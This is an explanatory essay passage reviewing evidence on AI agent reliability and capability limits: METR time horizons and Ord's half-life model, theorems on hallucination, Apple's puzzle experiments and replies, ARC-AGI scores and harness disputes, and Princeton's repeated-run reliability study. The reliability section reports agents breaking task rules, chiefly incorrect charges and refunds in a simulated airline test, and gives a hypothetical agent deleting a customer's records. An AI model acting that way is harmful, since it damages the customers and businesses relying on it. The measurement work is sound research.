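Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and sets agents the same tasks. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves over time. That increase is the agent's half-life, and it equals the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

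Under this model, one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. A delay of that size would support the reliability claim without implying a ceiling.

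The model fitted METR's early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, described the 80% horizons as roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

Claude Opus 4.5's results were much further from the prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09, on the set of tasks METR used before 2026. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

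Part of the gap probably comes from how METR estimates the two horizons. The data were thin, and METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. A value near the bottom of that range would bring the ratio back to 0.25. METR also reads both horizons off a single S-shaped curve fitted to all of a model's results, so they are not independent measurements.

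The curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon *h* and a steepness *β*, and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A few odd failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In a later METR (2026) note, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6 almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, but cut its 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, even though the results were strictly better. The note also describes a mistake in METR's calculation, corrected in March 2026, that had made every model's curve too shallow. METR published its figures for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before this correction. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also widened the gap between the two horizons.

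The mix of tasks also matters. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks in a test and 40 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but across the whole test its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes and its 50% horizon about 2 hours 20 minutes, a ratio of less than one sixth. This is because, as tasks get longer, the agent soon fails most of the hard ones but still succeeds at most of the easy ones. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote, and METR's results for GPT-5 fit it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

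A different explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early steps show whether they have understood it. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, *k*, to Ord's model. A value of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a value below 1 means a falling one. He estimated values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-rate assumption in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its large gap suggested a *k* close to the human value, but its estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents.

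Ord may have conceded too much, because Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we cannot tell from a curve like METR's whether the failure rate falls during each task or the curve reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks could have produced the curve, given the right mixture. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is well under a quarter of its 50% horizon.

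Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, because an agent that has succeeded once at an easy task will usually succeed again. Zhao used repeated attempts to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For five leading models, Zhao found some evidence of a rising rate on the older set of tasks, but on the newer set this evidence disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate could also mean only that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. The study is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao reports having checked the proofs. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

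The choice of curve matters most for work that requires very high reliability. For an agent with the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about four minutes if the failure rate is constant, but about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6. Existing data cannot show which curve is more accurate. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of faults.

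### Truths constructed to defeat every model

Several theorists have tried to prove that a model's error rate can never reach zero. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) work in a simplified formal world where a "ground-truth function" assigns the correct output to every possible input. They say a model hallucinates if its output is wrong for at least one input, and they prove that every LLM a computer could run hallucinates in this sense.

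The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues put all the models in one list and all possible questions in another. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, then do the same for the second model and the second question, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. More training does not help, because the list already includes every state that each model could reach. With a small extension of the argument, they make every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

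The argument relies on choosing the correct answers after seeing the models' answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the construction, acknowledges that the proof needs a ground truth defined outside the list of models. In the constructed world, the correct answer to question 17 is defined as something other than model 17's output. The proof therefore does not show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France or the safe dose of a common drug.

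The theorem also doesn't give a rate of error. A system that was wrong only about powers of ten would be wrong about infinitely many numbers, but would hardly ever fail on a number chosen at random from a large range of whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, accepts the theorem but argues that enough good training data can make such errors as rare as needed.

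Whether a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining depends on how hallucination is defined. In the formal world, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it doesn't match the correct output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which proves a related theorem, likewise treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. But if hallucination means a false statement presented as fact, as it does in everyday use, a model that always abstained would never hallucinate. It would also be useless, so the practical question is how often a model has to abstain to avoid errors.

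The theorem assumes nothing about how a model works or was trained, so it would also apply to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* illustrates the limit with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. A person asked for a sentence they cannot write would fail in the same way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem as a reason to add external aids, such as document search. These may well help in practice, but the theorem still covers a model combined with a fixed collection of documents, because a computer can run the combination. Since the limit applies equally to LLMs, hybrid systems and perhaps people, it cannot support a claim that LLMs in particular will stay below human level.

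### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how often a model errs. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it cannot use other people's birthdays to work out the birthday of someone who isn't in its training data.

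Kalai and colleagues base their bound on a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published. The share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. Suppose that a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and that 200 of them give a birthday mentioned nowhere else in the text. If later questions come from the same mixture of people, about 20% of them will concern birthdays missing from the training text. The model can only guess at those, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, a model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of them that appear only once in its training text.

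The bound applies to a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and it assumes that the model is roughly calibrated. It counts only false answers as errors, so a model can escape it by abstaining. The paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums on a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Few users would mind that such a system is a badly calibrated predictor of text.

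Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after later training to the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical one that leaves those questions blank. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. Answering with 90% confidence would then break even on average, and abstaining would score better at any lower confidence.

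People can't know a birthday they have never heard, so the statistics apply to them too. The reliability claim depends on whether models learn to recognise their own ignorance as well as people do, and whether they look things up when they can. The theorem doesn't settle either point, but it does usefully predict that errors will cluster in facts that the training text rarely mentions.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

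In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once, even if it is allowed to abstain. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, however often it says "don't know". A system is trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference on responsible computing.

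The AI system in the proof has to determine whether a given program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that refers to this system, and they name it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Its input is another program and a record of the AI system's reasoning about that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "always stops", the Gödel program runs the other program on this same input and then outputs a different result. Otherwise, it stops at once.

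If the AI system is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly judged to stop. But when asked whether the Gödel program always stops, an accurate system has to answer "don't know". If it answered "yes", someone could give the Gödel program a copy of itself and the record of that answer. The program would then have to run itself on the same input and output something different from its own output, which is a contradiction. A user who trusts the system can conclude from the first half of this argument that the program always stops, so the user has solved a problem that the system cannot.

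Abstaining keeps the system accurate, but the system is then not human-level, since the definition requires it to solve everything a person can. Relaxing the accuracy requirement does not help much. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and only have to give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the true value. For each such system, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

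The user's advantage is limited. The user's conclusion assumes that the system is accurate, and may be false if it isn't. A second AI system that made the same assumption could solve the problem just as easily. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that developers could build a new version to handle the old version's Gödel program, although the new version would have a Gödel program of its own.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used similar reasoning to argue that human minds can do what no machine can. The standard reply is that people cannot be certain of their own consistency either. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are superior in general, and they stress that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Under their strict definition, a system lacks human-level reasoning if it leaves even one problem about itself unsolved.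 An AI that did every job a person can do would fail that definition but still meet most published definitions of AGI.

### The cost of learning human behaviour

A final argument is about building a human-level system. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time to use. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person appreciably more often than chance.

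The paper proves that no efficient method can be guaranteed to do this unless a large class of hard problems also has efficient solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. As situations become more complex, the computation required would outgrow any realistic supply. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is possible in principle but that nobody will achieve it in practice by training on examples of behaviour. If they are right, their result would come close to proving the ceiling claim. Letting a system abstain would not help, because the theorem concerns finding a suitable program in the first place.

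Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples the AI learns from. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern of situations and behaviour. Human behaviour is only one such pattern, and may be much easier to learn than the worst cases on which the proof depends. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also intractable in general, yet delivery firms find good routes because their maps are not the worst cases and a good route is enough.

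Guerzhoy identifies two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that mathematicians could show that human-like behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It would also need to account for inductive bias, the tendency of any real learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. A method whose biases suited human behaviour could succeed where a general-purpose method would fail.

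The argument has the same gap when applied to people. Children learn much of human behaviour from far fewer examples than an LLM sees, so either the task is not hard in the relevant sense or children start with biases that make it manageable. Van Rooij and colleagues can accept the second explanation, since their theorem concerns methods that have to work for any pattern. But then the future of LLMs depends on whether their biases, together with everything developers add, suit the task well enough, which only experiments can show.

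## Experiments with unfamiliar problems

To test whether a model has learned a method or memorised answers, researchers need problems that did not appear in its training data. They usually write new problems or generate them with a program, then change one feature at a time, such as the names, the numbers or the length of the solution. A model that has learned the method should still solve the problems after any change that doesn't affect the method. If its accuracy falls sharply, it was probably relying on something else, though the experiment may not show what.

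*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, applied this design to school arithmetic. The researchers turned word problems from a well-known test into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and worse still when a problem contained an irrelevant detail, such as the undersized kiwis described earlier. Word problems allow only coarse control over difficulty. Four of the researchers and two others then studied puzzles, whose difficulty they could set exactly.

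### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, LLMs that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They distrusted scores on mathematics competitions because past problems circulate online and may end up in training data. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of one American competition than on the 2024 edition, although the people who took both had found the 2025 edition easier, if anything. This would make sense if the models had trained on the 2024 problems.

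The researchers chose four puzzles with short rules, so a program could check every move. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping, without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves restacking lettered blocks. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces or people.

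The fourth puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, has *n* discs stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. The largest disc can move from the first peg to the third only when all the others are on the middle peg. So the player has to move *n* − 1 discs to the middle peg, move the largest disc, and then move the *n* − 1 discs on top of it. If T(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need over a million. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution without adding any new rule.

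Most experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with matching models that answered without long reasoning. The researchers collected 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each answer. An attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight discs.

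The models also reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly wrote less, even though most of them were well below their token limit. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the researchers put the complete procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

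### Why a longer puzzle can look like a harder one

Adding discs makes the answer longer, so the compounding errors LeCun described could cause a collapse by themselves. If a model got 1% of its moves wrong, however many discs there were, it would solve the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time. With ten discs, it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts. A graph of these results would show a collapse, even though the model was equally good at every move.

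*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the effect of solution length separately from puzzle size. It kept the number of discs at ten and asked models for the first few moves, then for progressively more. The discs had labels in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper attributes the collapse to those errors rather than to a failure of reasoning.

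Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one version of this explanation. An LLM normally picks each token partly at random, so they also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. The collapse came slightly earlier, at eight discs, where the model had still solved 18.2% of attempts under the ordinary setting. But this only shows that random choice was not the cause, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still get one move in a hundred wrong.

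Other results are harder to explain with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake within 50 moves on the twelve-disc puzzle, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten discs. A constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both puzzles. It also would not explain why the models reasoned less on the largest puzzles. Accumulated errors can therefore explain the shape of the collapse, but probably not everything the models did.

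### Output limits and impossible crossings

Newspapers covered the paper within days, and critics soon objected to its methods. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that output limits had kept the models from writing out full solutions. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the solution for only about twelve discs. Lawsen admitted that the collapse came well before this limit and suggested that models stop early because they predict a long answer. In one replication, a model's output included part of the solution and a statement that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

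Apple's revised paper dropped the puzzles with more than twelve discs but rejected the general explanation that models failed because they stopped listing moves early. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the same explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still struggled from about eight discs. This is evidence against the idea that the model runs out of room to answer, but not against accumulated errors, because one mistake at any stage still ended the attempt. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, starting to struggle at four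 discs. They often moved discs back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule, which looks more like a failure to plan than an accumulation of errors.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for fifteen discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard textbook examples, so a model could have written one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues replied that letting models use tools would not show whether they can follow the steps themselves, and compared the test to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand.

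The two experiments measured different abilities. An engineer with a working program does not need the model to list the moves itself. That ability matters in work that no program can do, such as following a long chain of conditions in a contract. Even there, it matters whether the model picks the wrong move or loses track of the position. *LEAD* (2026) can distinguish between these errors because its format requires the model to write down each move and the resulting position.

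With enough checking, the same kind of model can produce very long solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The system made over a million moves without a mistake, which shows that a collapse at eight discs need not limit a system built from LLMs. But people designed the division into steps, so the experiment does not show that a model could have organised the work itself.

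The River Crossing experiment had a more basic flaw. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Apple's program had marked every answer to those puzzles as a failure. The revised paper covers only smaller groups and says that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on. It argues that the main finding still holds because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes eleven crossings.

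Gemini 2.5 Pro handled River Crossing much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with a two-seat boat, the kind that Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without anyone being separated from their own agent. Repeating this until everyone is across takes 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where the solver has to split pairs up and few sequences of crossings work.

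A puzzle's difficulty depends on more than the number of moves, and familiarity may also matter. Shojaee and colleagues found that models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggested that this may be because the web contains fewer solutions to large River Crossing puzzles. If they are right, the models' performance depended partly on what they had seen before, which the puzzles were supposed to rule out.

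### ARC-AGI's grids

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019 alongside his theory of intelligence, deal with familiarity by making every task different. Each task in the original test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and draw the complete result. In a simple task, the first grids might show green outlines and the second grids the same outlines filled with yellow, so the solver would have to fill in the closed outlines on the new grid.

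These tasks are supposed to be easy for people, but early estimates of human performance varied. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second test, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. An earlier study of 40 tasks put human accuracy at 83.8%. *H-ARC* (2024) then collected 15,744 attempts covering all 400 training tasks and all 400 public evaluation tasks. None of the outside studies covered the hidden tasks used in competitions, and they differed in who took part, how long people had and what interface they used. An AI system that scored 90% could have been above or below human level, depending on which estimate it was compared with.

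ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, had tasks that take more steps of reasoning and a larger, more consistent study of human performance. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained participants. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people needed an average of about 30 seconds for a task from the first test and 300 seconds for one from the second. Able people had solved nearly all of the first test without much effort, so the harder tasks also made it possible to measure higher levels of ability.

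OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's public contest, which limits entrants' computing power, reached 24% at $0.20 per task. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0% by September 2026. Both o3 and Astra are LLMs trained to reason before answering, so o3's low score had not revealed a limit of that general approach.

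### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the relevant information at the start. Elsewhere, people often have to find information by trying things out, so ARC Prize replaced the grids with turn-based games in its next test. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The games come without instructions, and the score depends partly on how many actions a player takes to solve them.

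ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but this does not mean that every person can solve every game. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

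The best model scored 0.50% in March 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness in September, and the 81.2% score that Infobae reported came in November.

Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise a long history. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

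The argument over these conditions had begun in July, when OpenAI gave Sol the same two features. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that a test should use the same settings that OpenAI uses to train and sell its models.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The first argument is strong, because without common conditions nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more helpful software.

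The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their thinking from one move earlier. A model in the Standard harness has only the notes it kept, so its score partly measures how well it takes notes, a useful skill that the human testers did not need.

Astra's score depended heavily on the setup. Across different levels of reasoning effort, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The lowest Provider Adapter score came with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement may have come from better handling of the game history. ARC Prize switched on both features together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

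Comparing scores across the two conditions is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Part of that difference came from the harness. On the Standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result.

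Companies that sell or promote harnesses have made even stronger claims. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, which scored 30.16% under ARC Prize's conditions. Nobody has independently verified the figure. If it holds up on games the developers had never seen, much of Opus 5's apparent weakness came from the harness.

### From test scores to general ability

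A failure is good evidence of a limit only if the task was possible, the model had a fair chance to complete it, and later models also fail. *The Illusion of Thinking* included some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, and Sol did not have a fair chance in the test that produced its original ARC-AGI-3 score. Researchers have also often drawn conclusions before later models could be tested. In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* inferred from models' poor results on interactive tests that they had "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Six months later, Astra finished most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median successful player.

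Low scores on a new ARC-AGI test are partly a result of its design, since ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Tasks chosen this way can show that a gap exists, but not how large it is across everything people do.

The time AI takes to catch up is more informative. The original test remained difficult from 2019 to 2024, ARC-AGI-2 for about a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months if the Provider Adapter counts. This is strong evidence against the ceiling claim for self-contained puzzles and some support for predictions of fast progress. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because developers follow these tests closely and can train models on similar puzzles once they know the format.

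High scores in one format have not always predicted high scores in the next. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles but 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3's games in the Standard harness. The harness may explain much of this difference, since grid puzzles, unlike the games, don't require the solver to remember earlier moves.

A better test of generality would measure a model's first attempt at a kind of problem its developers did not expect. A published benchmark can do this only once, so scores from the day it is released are more useful for this purpose than a record set a year later.

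ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. Few people could do well at either. If its next test drops the requirement that ordinary people find the tasks easy, that will suggest it has become difficult to find puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, at least on a screen. A low score on such a test would be much weaker evidence that AI is below human level.

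## Experiments on whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

A test score is an average, so even a high one gives little information about whether a model that solved a task once would solve it again. To find out, researchers have to run the same task several times. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with models from 2024 to 2026, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their experiment is probably the most direct test yet of the reliability claim. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability. But some parts of reliability improved much more than others, and researchers who measured it differently have found larger gains.

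### Success once and success every time

Two agents can each succeed in 80% of their attempts on the same test but differ in consistency. One might always solve the same 80% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each task. The Princeton team measures outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is an agent's success rate on a given task, and averages the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

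An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy. Many researchers instead use pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts at a task, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all *k*. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines both. Over five attempts, both are 80% for the first agent. The second agent succeeds at least once on 99.97% of tasks, but all five times on only 33%. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version works would do better with the second agent. An airline that wants every customer with the same request to get the same correct answer would prefer the first, as long as it knew which requests to leave to its staff.

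An average score can stay steady while individual results vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet the model passed only 15 cases in all five runs. It failed one case in all five and had mixed results on the other 16.

### Four dimensions and one score

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues check whether an agent reaches the same outcome on each run, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.

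They measure robustness by changing the conditions and dividing the agent's new accuracy by its original accuracy, so an agent that does just as well after the change scores 1. In one version, tools sometimes fail. In another, data arrive in a different format, such as a departure time of 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. In a third, a language model rewrites the request as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and small mistakes.

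To measure predictability, the team asks the agent after each task to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. An agent can be perfectly calibrated while giving every task the same rating, so the team also measures discrimination, or how well the ratings separate successes from failures. They pair each success with each failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher rating. Random ratings would give 0.5. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination.

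Safety here means only how often an agent breaks a rule while doing a legitimate task and how much harm the breach could do. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. The team treats safety as a separate requirement and leaves it out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions. It does this because the worst failures are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaved well in 99 tasks and deleted a customer's records in the hundredth would score 0.99 for safety, and including that figure would probably raise its overall score.

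### Two years of models

The team ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer but that take several steps of web browsing, reading files or running code, and the team used 165 of them. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

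Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model's settings allowed it, the team turned off random token selection, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. In further runs, the team reworded requests, changed data formats and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable on GAIA. The team suggests that the short list of permitted actions in τ-bench makes it easier for agents to behave consistently. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different search.

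Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Many models remained sensitive to rewording, although the latest ones were generally a little better.

Calibration and rule-following clearly improved. The least accurate agent on the tracker followed every rule in 67% of its tasks, compared with 99% for the most accurate agent. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

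The tracker's figures show that confidence ratings can add little information beyond an agent's overall success rate. The most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.81 for predictability. It would have scored 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence on every task.

### Limits of the measurements

The apparent size of the improvement in reliability depends partly on the scale. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent (16.7%) has an overall reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable agent, with an accuracy of 74.6%, scores 0.87. The gap in accuracy is about three times the gap in reliability. But most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so that third has little room to rise. The gains in accuracy and reliability are much closer when measured by how much they reduce the shortfall from a perfect score. The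 more reliable agent has 70% fewer failures and 58% less unreliability.

The consistency formula also hides some progress. As an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 100%, its consistency falls from 1 to 0 at 50% and then climbs back to 1. The tracker's outcome scores roughly follow this pattern. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80, one with 50.3% scored 0.55, and the four most accurate scored between 0.81 and 0.87. The weakest of these was consistent mostly because it kept failing, so the formula gives it nearly the same score as the best agents, even though an employer would find them much better. Still, a score of 0.85 over five runs means that results varied between runs on somewhere between 16% and 23% of tasks, which is a lot for work that nobody checks.

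Five runs are too few for fine comparisons. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on every task would have an average consistency score of about 0.49, not 0.36, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. On τ-bench, with only 26 tasks, one failure on a task that an agent otherwise always solves lowers its consistency by about 0.025. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point gain in average accuracy on a 500-task test takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

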